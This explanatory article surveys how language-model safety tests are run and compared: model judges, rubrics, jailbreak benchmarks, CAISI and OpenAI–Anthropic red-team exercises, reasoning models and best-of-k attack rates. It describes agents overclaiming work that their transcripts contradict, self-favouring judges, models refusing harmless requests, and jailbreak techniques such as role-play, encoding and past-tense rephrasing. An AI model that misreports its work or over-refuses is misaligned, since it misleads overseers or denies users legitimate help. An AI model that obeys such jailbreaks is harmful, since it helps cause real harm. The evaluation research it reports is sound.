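# AI models as judges of their own outputs, and why safety-test pass rates are hard to compare

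## What it means for a model to pass a safety test

A safety test of a language model measures how often the model helps with harmful requests. Testers send the model requests it should refuse, decide whether it complied with each one, and report the share where it did or the share where it did not. Developers publish these figures in the documents they release with new models. Researchers use them to rank models and attacks, and some benchmarks are meant to inform purchasing and regulation.

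The *target model* is the model under test. The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful compliance. In large tests the judge is now usually another language model, which is cheap and fast. But the published safety figure then depends on both the target model's behaviour and the judge's classification of it, and a reader who sees only the figure cannot separate the two.

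### From the request to the published claim

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, began with 264 plain harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, privacy and defamation. Eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) received each request first as written and then inside a jailbreak, a reworking of the request that aims to get past the model's refusals, for instance by setting it in a role-play or encoding the text. The harmful aim stays the same, so the difference in results shows what the attack added. Across all the models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, a difference that a test using only one version would miss.

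A safety test may cover the software around a model as well as the model itself. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separated model-level safeguards, such as refusals learned in training, from system-level safeguards, such as filters that other software applies to the model's input and output. A downloaded model has only its own refusals unless somebody builds filters around it. Many of the models tested are now *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate reasoning, visible or hidden, before the final answer. A setting called *reasoning effort* controls how much they reason, so the same model can behave differently in a test at different settings.

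Next the judge reads the answer, with the original request as context, and applies a *rubric*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an AI-testing network of nine countries and the European Union, defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. The MLCommons rubric has two scales from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and Enablement measures whether it gives information that materially helps someone carry out the act. For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. For the other two, privacy and sexual content, only Enablement counts. An answer that condemns burglary and then explains in usable detail how to do it scores 0 on Legitimization and 2 on Enablement, so it fails. A neutral description of burglary that contains only common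 knowledge scores 1 on both scales and passes.

Then comes the count. Write P for a harmful request, R for the target model's answer, and J(R; P) for the judge's verdict, which is 1 for harmful compliance and 0 otherwise. Over n requests with one answer each,

attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ)

and the *pass rate* is one minus the *attack success rate*, provided that both use the same counting rule. Many papers use the name "attack success rate" even for plain requests with no attack around them.

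The last step turns the rate into a claim, which can lose a good deal of information. Maple and colleagues divide each model's rate of violating answers by that of a fixed reference model and convert the ratio into one of five grades. If the reference model gave violating answers to 20% of requests, a model at 25% would have a ratio of 1.25 and be graded Good, while a model at 35% would have a ratio of 1.75 and be graded Fair. Neither grade shows how much of the rate came from the attacks and how much was present before them.

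A model can also get a perfect pass rate by refusing every request, which is why Maple and colleagues want people to read safety scores alongside capability scores. Testers also disagree about what counts as failing. Maple and colleagues sometimes could not reproduce the attack success rates in the original papers, which they attribute partly to the lack of a standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count a success whenever the model does not explicitly refuse. Others require a substantive attempt at an answer, or an answer that fulfils the harmful aim, so the same answer can pass under one definition and fail under another.

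### A short history of model judges

The practice of counting every non-refusal as a successful attack comes from early automated judges, which simply searched answers for stock refusal phrases. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explained that a model can stop refusing and still produce nothing useful, such as an enthusiastic in-character reply with no information in it. Keyword-based results also depend on things that have little to do with safety. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the answer could change keyword-based attack success rates by up to 30%, and earlier papers had not standardised that length.

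People make better judges, but they are slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on labelling 1,361 answers, with five people grading each one. Comparing several models under several attacks can easily produce more answers than that.

Asking another language model to judge the outputs became the usual approach. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues first studied this systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), and called it "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 on chatbot answers agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result was about which answers people preferred, so it may not hold for judgments of harm. There are also judges specialised for safety. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) traces them from Llama Guard in 2023 to WildGuard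 in 2024, and is critical of how they hold up under attack.

Standard request sets appeared in 2024, and some included a judge. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. Their HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours and a trained classifier to judge most of the answers. Souly and colleagues released 313 requests and a judge that scores how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether it refuses. *JailbreakBench* (2024) added an archive of attacks so other groups could rerun them.

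This helped, but it left the field with several standards. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and finds that they still define success differently, which makes results hard to compare across studies. Official guidance is recent. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice of January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The NAAIMES guide, published that July, deals mostly with capability tests and excludes refusal testing.

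### Three meanings of "self-evaluation"

A model that can judge answers can judge its own. People call this self-evaluation, but they also use the term for two other practices that raise quite different problems.

Self-judging, in the narrowest sense, means that a model grades its own answers. This happens in a safety comparison whenever the judge is also one of the models being tested. It is also routine in software work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents (models that act through software tools) that write code and then review it themselves. This is cheaper than setting up a separate judge because the model is already running. Two biases can distort the grade. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own text above equally good text by others. *Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably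 when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Maple and colleagues guarded against such problems by excluding the models that made up their judge from the group they tested.

A model can also report on a test it has run. For example, a tester might tell an agent to send 100 requests to a target model and summarise the results, and the agent might reply that it has completed all 100. People rely on such reports because a long run leaves more records than anyone wants to read. But a report can be refuted by the *transcript*, the full record of every input, output and tool call in the run. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, call it overclaiming when the transcript contradicts the report, as when an agent claims to have read a file it never opened. Their agents were reviewing documents and code, not running safety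 tests, but the same check would work for either.

A developer can also publish results for its own model, because outsiders have limited access to it. They usually do not have the model before release, and afterwards the terms of service may forbid them to attack it, which is one reason Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models. Even if the developer used only human judges, so that no model graded itself, readers would still have to worry about the developer's incentives. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively.

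A developer could combine these practices by letting its model grade its own answers, letting an agent built on the same model summarise the run, and publishing the summary. One practice can also serve as a check on another. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI now check their own models for false claims of success and discuss these claims in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release.

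### Is model A safer than model B?

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 harmful requests to two models, A and B, and each model answers each request once. The judge flags 46 of A's answers and 60 of B's as harmful compliance.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Answers flagged by the judge | 46 | 60 |
| Attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Pass rate | 54% | 40% |

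These are *one-shot rates*, because each is based on a single answer per request. Concluding from them that A is safer than B requires further assumptions.

The test shows that the judge flagged 14 more of B's answers than of A's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this a descriptive statement, and it covers only the requests, answers and verdicts in this test. "A is safer than B" is an inferential claim, because it also covers requests that the tester never sent and answers that the models would give on another day. It is an evaluative claim as well, because it assumes that being safer means complying less often with such requests.

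They compare this to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know how future patients will do. In statistics, the observed number is the *estimate*, and the unknown quantity it is meant to approximate is the *estimand*.

For a safety test, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand as a probability:

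α = Pr[ s(R; P) = 1 ]

P is a request drawn at random from the population of harmful requests the tester cares about, and R is the model's answer to it. The function s gives the verdict of an ideal judge, who applies a precise definition of harmful compliance and never makes a mistake. The tester has no access to the whole population or to s, so they use a list of 100 requests and the fallible judge J instead. So 0.46 and 0.60 are estimates of the unknown values of α for models A and B, and the headline is a claim about those unknown values.

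Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together are enough to make the comparison meaningful. One is *conceptual coherence*, which means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. A trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The comparison of A and B would also fail if the tester had reached A through a product with filters and B as a bare model, and then drawn a conclusion about the models alone. In a real case, Maple and colleagues found that attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers in their benchmark by an average of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in an earlier release. They warn against reading this as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

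The other condition is *measurement validity*, which means that the observed rates accurately measure the estimands. Some of the 100 requests may not be harmful, or they may be a poor sample of the harmful requests that people actually make. The judge may also err more often on one model's answers than on the other's, in which case two models that comply equally often can score 46 and 60. The MLCommons judge, for example, flagged 37.9% of the answers that human annotators had considered safe. Even with an accurate judge, the test needs a sound definition of "unsafe". Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The results would have nothing to do with safety, even if the judge applied that rule perfectly.

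These conditions apply only when someone compares two rates. A tester who just wants to know whether a model can be made to misbehave doesn't need a rate, because one clearly harmful answer is enough to show that it can.

A and B got the same requests, the same number of tries and the same judge, but Chouldechova and colleagues think that identical treatment is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. A tester measuring toxic speech in Canada, for example, needs one definition of it but different procedures for English and French. Identical treatment would not be sufficient if A's developer had included the 100 requests, with example refusals, in A's training data, because A's 54 passes would then partly reflect what it had memorised.

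## Putting the same hostile requests to several models

A model's response depends on its configuration as well as the request. Chouldechova and colleagues write the response as R = L(P; φ), where L is the target model, P is the request and φ is the configuration, meaning the system prompt, the sampling temperature, the length limit and any other settings chosen by the tester or the provider. A pass rate therefore describes a model in one configuration. A tester who compares two models has to pick a configuration for each, but some settings exist for only one of the models or are controlled by a company that does not publish them.

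### Settings that can change the result

The *system prompt* is the standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. OpenAI (2025) could not fully match it when testing Anthropic's Claude models alongside its own. In one test, each model had to act as a maths tutor and withhold the final answer from prompts designed to extract it. OpenAI's models accept a second layer of standing instructions, the developer message, which Claude models lack. With a developer message, OpenAI's o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, but OpenAI ran the main comparison without it so that all the models worked from the same kind of instruction. GPT-4.1 therefore scored lower in that comparison than it would in a product that uses the developer message.

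*Sampling temperature* controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. It may have little effect on the one-shot attack success rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling configurations, that rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. Temperature matters far more when a test counts the best of many attempts.

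Length limits affect more than keyword-based rates when the target is a reasoning model. If the limit also covers reasoning, the model can run out of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before it starts its answer. Reasoning effort affects how often this happens. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, they used different reasoning settings even for the same models. OpenAI mostly ran Claude with reasoning enabled. Anthropic ran the Claude models without it in its largest experiment, described in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025).

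With open-weight models, the tester also has to choose who runs the model. Several companies may serve the same weights, and each can add filters or store the parameters at lower numerical precision to save money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the centre used an 8-bit version rather than the original 16-bit one because Z.ai itself seems to serve the 8-bit version. To check for errors, the centre reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence about refusals, which lower precision could in principle change without affecting the science and maths answers. The centre also warns that tests through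 Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

An easier precaution is to send requests to both models through the same intermediary, so that any filter it applies would affect both. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) did this for five pairs of models, each pair from one family.

Filters probably make the largest difference. Suppose models C and D each comply with 12 of 30 harmful requests, but D's developer runs a filter that blocks 9 of D's 12 harmful answers. Through their public services, C has an attack success rate of 40% and D has one of 10%, although the two models refuse equally often. Testers need the filter on to measure what the public can get, and off to study the models' training. OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some of their external filters for the other's tests.

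### One attack for every model, or the strongest for each

A tester can send every model the same attack text, or look for the attack that works best on each one. A fixed attack measures how the models respond to that attack, and a different attack can reverse the ranking. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, ran 35 ready-made attacks from seven categories on three pairs of models, including DeepSeek R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek V3. Prompts from one automated attack method succeeded 81.5% of the time against R1 and 3.7% of the time against V3. But requests for malicious code succeeded more often against V3 (89.5%) than against R1 (64.2%).

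Averaged over all 35 attacks, R1 looks safer than V3, with an attack success rate of 34.9% against 39.1%. But 17 of those attacks are variants of a single role-play. Giving the seven attack categories equal weight puts R1 at 46.7% and V3 at 38.2%, which makes V3 look safer. Neither weighting is obviously right, since nobody knows how often real attackers use each category.

The origin of a fixed attack also matters. In one of OpenAI's tests, human testers had developed hostile conversations against particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude did well. OpenAI had expected this because the conversations targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Claude may have other weaknesses that the replay did not test.

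Choosing the strongest attack for each model is closer to what a determined attacker would do. The models then receive different texts, so a fair comparison gives each the same pool of attacks and the same search budget. But picking the attack that scored best inflates its measured success rate. Suppose 30 jailbreaks each have a true success rate of 10% against some model, and a tester tries every one on the same 30 requests. If the results are independent, there is a slightly better than even chance that the best jailbreak will succeed on at least 7 requests, or 23%, which is more than double the true rate.

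The usual remedy is to choose the attack using one set of requests and measure it on another. CAISI did this in its test of agent hijacking, where the emails or documents that an agent reads contain hostile instructions. CAISI doesn't mention such a split in its description of its jailbreak test.

The set of attacks used also limits the claim. Developers can train a model to resist jailbreaks that are already public, but they do not always do so. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a jailbreak that someone posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and that worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro. A model that resists every attack in a public collection may still be vulnerable to a new one.

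### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment documents most of these choices. Its main safeguards test consists of 30 requests for help with offensive cyber operations, such as sabotage, developing exploits and evading defences. Many cyber tasks have legitimate uses, so CAISI clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each request. It gave every model the requests without a jailbreak, and then inside whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against that model.

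Model graders scored the answers in two ways. The first score is the share of answers that fully comply with the request. The second measures an answer's detail as the percentage of request-relevant keywords it contains, under a rubric specific to each question. CAISI added the detail score because a model may respond to a jailbreak without giving any useful information.

GLM-5.2 fully complied with few of the cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. Even the best of the 30 jailbreaks against it tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker who had only those jailbreaks would often have learned more by asking directly.

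CAISI does not explain the drop. It may occur because a jailbreak usually gives the model something to do besides answering, such as keeping up a role or following an odd format, and the answer can then sound compliant but say little of substance. Souly and colleagues built their benchmark to address this kind of empty success. A well-known jailbreak may also make a harmful request easier to recognize, so that the model refuses something it would have partly answered if asked plainly. The detail score covers every answer, including refusals, so either effect would lower it. CAISI's choice of jailbreak might also contribute. CAISI does not specify whether "most effective" refers to compliance or to detail, and if it means compliance, another of the 30 might have produced more detailed answers.

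The low compliance rate also seems to depend on the requests stating malicious intent. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten longer tasks in which an agent develops exploits for software flaws, with up to 300 turns per task, and counted the messages before the model or its filters stopped helping. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive cyber work that isn't framed as malicious. The results on the 30 requests alone might have suggested that the model was well guarded in this area.

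On a separate set of sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the tested US models and gave more detail, but it answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models. The scores measure compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counts the same as a correct one.

In the safeguards tests, the closed models (GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus) ran with the filters that the public gets, including any specialised classifiers. GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese open-weight models ran with no added filters, as they would for anyone who downloaded them. This is a sensible way to test what a member of the public can extract from each model by prompting. It cannot show whether GPT-5.5 has better trained refusals than GLM-5.2, because the filters may account for some or all of the gap between their results.

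The Chinese models are easier to compare with each other, because CAISI ran all of them on its own servers without filters. CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" to jailbreaks than the others. The wording is cautious, and with 30 requests, a single answer changes the rate by 3.3 percentage points.

The document also uses the same name for two configurations of a closed model. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. A reader who combines GPT-5.5's cyber capability score with its refusal rate is therefore combining results from two systems, only one of which the public can use.

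CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because CAISI tested only misuse through prompts. Anyone who holds the weights can also alter the model to remove its refusals, a procedure known as abliteration.

### Earlier comparisons

This kind of test drew wide attention in early 2025, when Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, compared several models shortly after the release of DeepSeek R1. They sampled 50 requests from 400 HarmBench behaviours and used an algorithm to search automatically for a jailbreak for each. All the models ran at temperature 0, and people checked the results of automatic refusal detection. The attack success rate was the share of requests for which the search succeeded, and R1's was 100%.

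The 50 items were harmful requests, and the algorithm supplied the attacks, but Fortune (2025) described the items as common jailbreak prompts. SecurityWeek listed six models in the comparison. Capacity, a trade publication, reported rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Futurism reported 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1. Cisco's own text calls the OpenAI model o1-preview in one place and o1 in another, though these are different releases.

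Cisco suggested that R1's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and training on its own reasoning, may have compromised its safety. The comparison gives little support for this. Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, failed on 48 of the 50 requests, only two fewer than R1. OpenAI's model, the only other reasoning model in the test, did much better than either. Still, the search was able to break R1 on every sampled request, which is serious in itself.

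OpenAI and Anthropic were more careful about the limits of their August 2025 exercise. In its main jailbreak test, OpenAI used 60 questions in roughly 20 variations each and averaged the scores over the 10% of attempts with the most harmful results. This falls between the two attack designs, because all the models get the same variations but the worst tenth can differ from model to model, as it did here. The Claude models were weakest when a prompt rephrased the request as a question about the past, while o3's failures came mostly from encoded text and a few translations. A test with only one of those techniques would have favoured one company or the other.

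OpenAI's staff then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that errors by the automatic grader explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. They also found that the Claude models sometimes resisted requests in rarely used languages because the models did not understand what was being asked. Such a pass is weak evidence of safety, since a more capable version of the same model might fail.

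Bowman and colleagues had an agent built on Claude improvise long conversations with each model from about 250 seed prompts, so no two models received the same words. The agent held roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model and another 250 of 80 turns, and a Claude judge scored the results. The team warns that the absolute scores mean nothing because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of seeds. It trusts clear differences between models, such as the greater willingness of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to help with misuse when a system prompt encouraged it. Both companies declined to offer exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better than the other's.

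A month later CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models alongside GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gave ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models. It also said CAISI had run the models from local weights instead of through the vendors' services. That can be true only of the open-weight models, since the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public.

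The 94% and GLM-5.2's low compliance rate come from different tests, and the later test describes a different way of choosing the jailbreak. Chinese developers may have improved their safeguards enormously in the nine months between the tests, but these two figures can't show that. CAISI's 2026 assessment includes DeepSeek V4 under the same conditions as GLM-5.2, so it is a much better basis for comparing the two models' developers.

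### What the judge reads when a model reasons

A reasoning model produces both its reasoning and a final answer, and the tester has to decide which of them the judge will read. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) labels only the final answer. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark built from the outputs of four reasoning models, labels the safety of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer separately.

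Whether a judge reads a model's reasoning as well as its answer can change the rate considerably. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (November 2026) reports 6,000 runs on three models, using planted text designed to make them reveal values from a protected database. A run counted as a success if a complete value appeared anywhere in the output. Of the successful attacks, 20.8% exposed the value only in the reasoning, 67.7% only in the answer and 11.4% in both. A judge that read only the answers would have missed about a fifth of the successes, so a true rate of 50% would have been measured as about 40%.

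A scorer can detect a leaked database value by looking for an exact match, but harmful content in reasoning is harder to identify. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes reasoning that considers potentially unsafe possibilities before turning towards a safe response, and it is not obvious when considering a harmful request becomes fulfilling it. The TRACE team tested 18 guardrail models, which are classifiers that detect unsafe content, and found that reasoning was substantially harder for them to judge than prompts or answers. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that R1's reasoning was less safe than its final answers on most benchmarks, but some of that difference might have come from the judging.

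A model's answer is a poor guide to its reasoning. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, a GPT-4o judge found that the final answer followed consistently from the reasoning in only 52.8% of responses on general reasoning tasks, rising to 66.4% after additional safety training. Safe reasoning can also precede an unsafe answer, the reverse of the usual worry. In one of OpenAI's transcripts, Claude Opus 4's reasoning identified an attempt to extract a password and concluded that the right output was an empty string, but its answer contained the password.

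Whether harmful reasoning should count depends on who can see it. Anyone who runs R1 on their own computer can read all its reasoning, so harmful instructions in it reach the user even if the answer is a refusal. Developers of closed models often hide the reasoning, and Bowman and colleagues had to leave out evaluations that relied on private reasoning text. If testers score reasoning wherever it is visible, open-weight models have more text in which to fail. Scoring only answers avoids this, but it ignores reasoning that users of open-weight models can read. The best solution is probably to publish the answer-only rate for every model and a second rate for those with visible reasoning.

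Sometimes there is no answer to score. A model's reasoning may arrive at a refusal and then hit the token limit, so that the judge receives an empty text. Suppose a model gets 100 requests and produces 50 explicit refusals, 30 harmful answers and 20 empty ones. Its pass rate depends on a rule that papers rarely mention:

| Treatment of the 20 empty answers | Pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| They contain nothing harmful, so they pass | 70% |
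| They contain no explicit refusal, so they fail | 50% |
| The tester leaves them out | 62.5% (50 of 80) |

The judge may not follow the intended rule either. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an earlier study whose trained judge flagged outputs as harmful when they contained only a technical marker, such as an end-of-text marker. The researchers had to filter these out. Rerunning the empty cases with a higher token limit would at least show what the model does when it has room to finish.

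### Turning reasoning on and off

People often expect reasoning to make a model safer, because it gives the model a chance to identify a harmful request. Many studies test this by comparing a reasoning model with a related model that was trained separately, so any difference in safety could come from the training instead of the reasoning. For example, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares instruction-tuned models with distilled reasoning versions, and the two DeepSeek models that Krishna and colleagues used also differ in training.

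Ri and colleagues avoided the problem by switching reasoning on and off in four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, sampled 32 answers to each under both settings, and recorded whether most of the 32 were refusals. This majority result was the same under both settings for 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set. Where it changed, no model improved on both sets. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B refused too readily, while the other three tended to comply too readily.

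They also looked at when the decision to refuse or comply happens. They cut each reasoning text off after 20%, 40% and so on, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, 4q(1 − q) is 1 when refusals and compliance are evenly split and 0 when all the answers agree. Its average was already below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning. A value of 0.2 corresponds to about 95% of the answers going the same way. A simple classifier could also predict the outcome fairly well from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. So in these models, most of the visible reasoning comes after the decision is largely settled. The largest of the four models has about 20 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

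*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* also includes a switchable pair, the thinking and instruct versions of the much larger Qwen3 235B. Each model in the study received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless but sensitive ones per run, and the paper scores it by

calibration = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

A model that refuses everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Qwen3 scored 0.43 with thinking and 0.65 without, and the version without thinking did better on both kinds of request. Of five reasoning models, only DeepSeek R1 clearly beat its non-reasoning counterpart, scoring 0.71 against V3's 0.54.

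The choice of measure made an even bigger difference than the reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful requests, which put it third of 17 models by attack success rate. But it also refused 49% of the harmless ones, so it ranked sixteenth on calibration, with a score of 0.47. GPT-4.1 Mini refused fewer harmful requests, 90%, and ranked first on calibration with 0.83. The formula counts a needless refusal as being as bad as a harmful answer, which few people would accept for the most dangerous topics. Still, the example shows how much a safety ranking can favor models that are reluctant to answer requests in general.

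These findings do not settle whether reasoning helps. Krishna and colleagues found that reasoning models did slightly better on average (42.5% against 45.5%), but the average hid large differences in both directions. OpenAI found that Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning on the maths-tutor test. A tester can't assume that the highest reasoning effort is the safest setting, or that a result at one setting holds at another.

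### Are the requests really harmful?

All of this assumes that a good model would refuse the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues checked that assumption for a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large AI companies. They were suspicious because models often complied without a jailbreak. The original study reported compliance rates from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and between 80 and 94% in some categories.

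Many of the requests were innocuous. The adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps and an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Answering these would not violate the policies on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the "political activities" category with OpenAI's policy. One was a clear violation to answer, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. The original study had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy.

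If a model refuses the one clear violation and answers the other nine requests, its attack success rate in the category is 90%, even though it produced no clear violations. A stricter model that also refuses the seven borderline requests scores 20%. The second model looks far safer, but the two differ mainly in how they handle requests on which reasonable people disagree.

CAISI mostly removes this doubt by writing a malicious purpose into every request. This makes the requests easier to recognise, however, and real attackers have no reason to announce their intentions, as GLM-5.2's behaviour on the exploit tasks illustrates. Results also depend on whose rules define harm. OpenAI picked its 60 questions to probe areas that its own policies prohibit, so a Claude model could fail by giving an answer that Anthropic permits.

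Even a list of plainly harmful requests can be too easy to reveal much difference between models. Ri and colleagues left the standard benchmarks out of their harmful set because the models they studied already had near-perfect scores on them.

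## How repeated attempts and small samples change the pass rate

Models A and B each answered 100 requests once, with attack success rates of 46% and 60%. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request may comply if someone sends it again. A tester who allows several attempts per request can therefore report a much higher attack success rate for the same model. Because 100 requests is a small sample, some of the gap between A and B may also be due to chance.

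### From one attempt to many

Suppose a model complies with a particular harmful request with probability p each time, and that the attempts are independent. It refuses one attempt with probability 1 − p, and it refuses all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.01, this is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

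A test contains many requests, and p differs between them. The *best-of-k rate* for the whole test is the average over its n requests:

best-of-k rate = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

The one-shot rate depends only on the mean of the pᵢ, but the best-of-k rate also depends on how the pᵢ vary across requests. Suppose models E and F both have a one-shot rate of 10%. E has a 10% chance of complying with any given request on each attempt. F always complies with a tenth of the requests and never with the others.

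| Attempts per request | Model E | Model F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10% |

Repeated attempts make no difference to F, because each of its requests either works the first time or never works. E is the opposite extreme, because the best-of-k rate for a given mean is highest when every request has the same p. Putting a test's average one-shot rate into the formula for a single request therefore usually overestimates the best-of-k rate.

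The way compliance is spread across requests can also reverse a ranking. If A complied with every request 46% of the time, its best-of-10 rate would be above 99%. If B always complied with 60 of the requests and never with the other 40, its best-of-10 rate would still be 60%, so B would look worse than A on one attempt but better on ten. The one-shot results don't rule this out, so they can't show which model would comply with fewer requests if someone kept trying.

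Real models fall between E and F. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of p with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large k this gives

best-of-k rate ≈ 1 − C × k^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that the paper uses in a simulation, the one-shot rate is 9%. The best-of-100 rate is about 74% and the best-of-1,000 rate about 89%. If every request had p = 9%, the rate would already exceed 99% at 50 attempts. The requests with very small p are the ones that hold out, and they determine how fast the rate climbs at large k.

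Feng and colleagues tested the method with three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 159 HarmBench requests and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12.04 points. The formula fails on requests with no successes in the first 100 attempts, because it predicts they will never succeed. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

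They also found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini changed with the number of attempts. One attack randomly alters letters and capitalisation, and the other appends text written by a trained model to the request. The random alterations did worse on a single attempt but were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 93% of requests, against 75% for the trained attack.

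### A published comparison of 392 answers with one

The number of attempts has distorted published results. Huang and colleagues (2023) developed an attack that varies the settings for sampling a model's answers. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the study arrived at these figures.

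For the new attack, Huang and colleagues drew eight answers under each of 49 sampling configurations, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. For the older attack, they ran 500 steps of the search, took the final string and generated one answer. The new attack's 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the older attack's 0.31 is a one-shot rate. If each answer to a request has at least a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 is at least 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that the older attack produced during its search.

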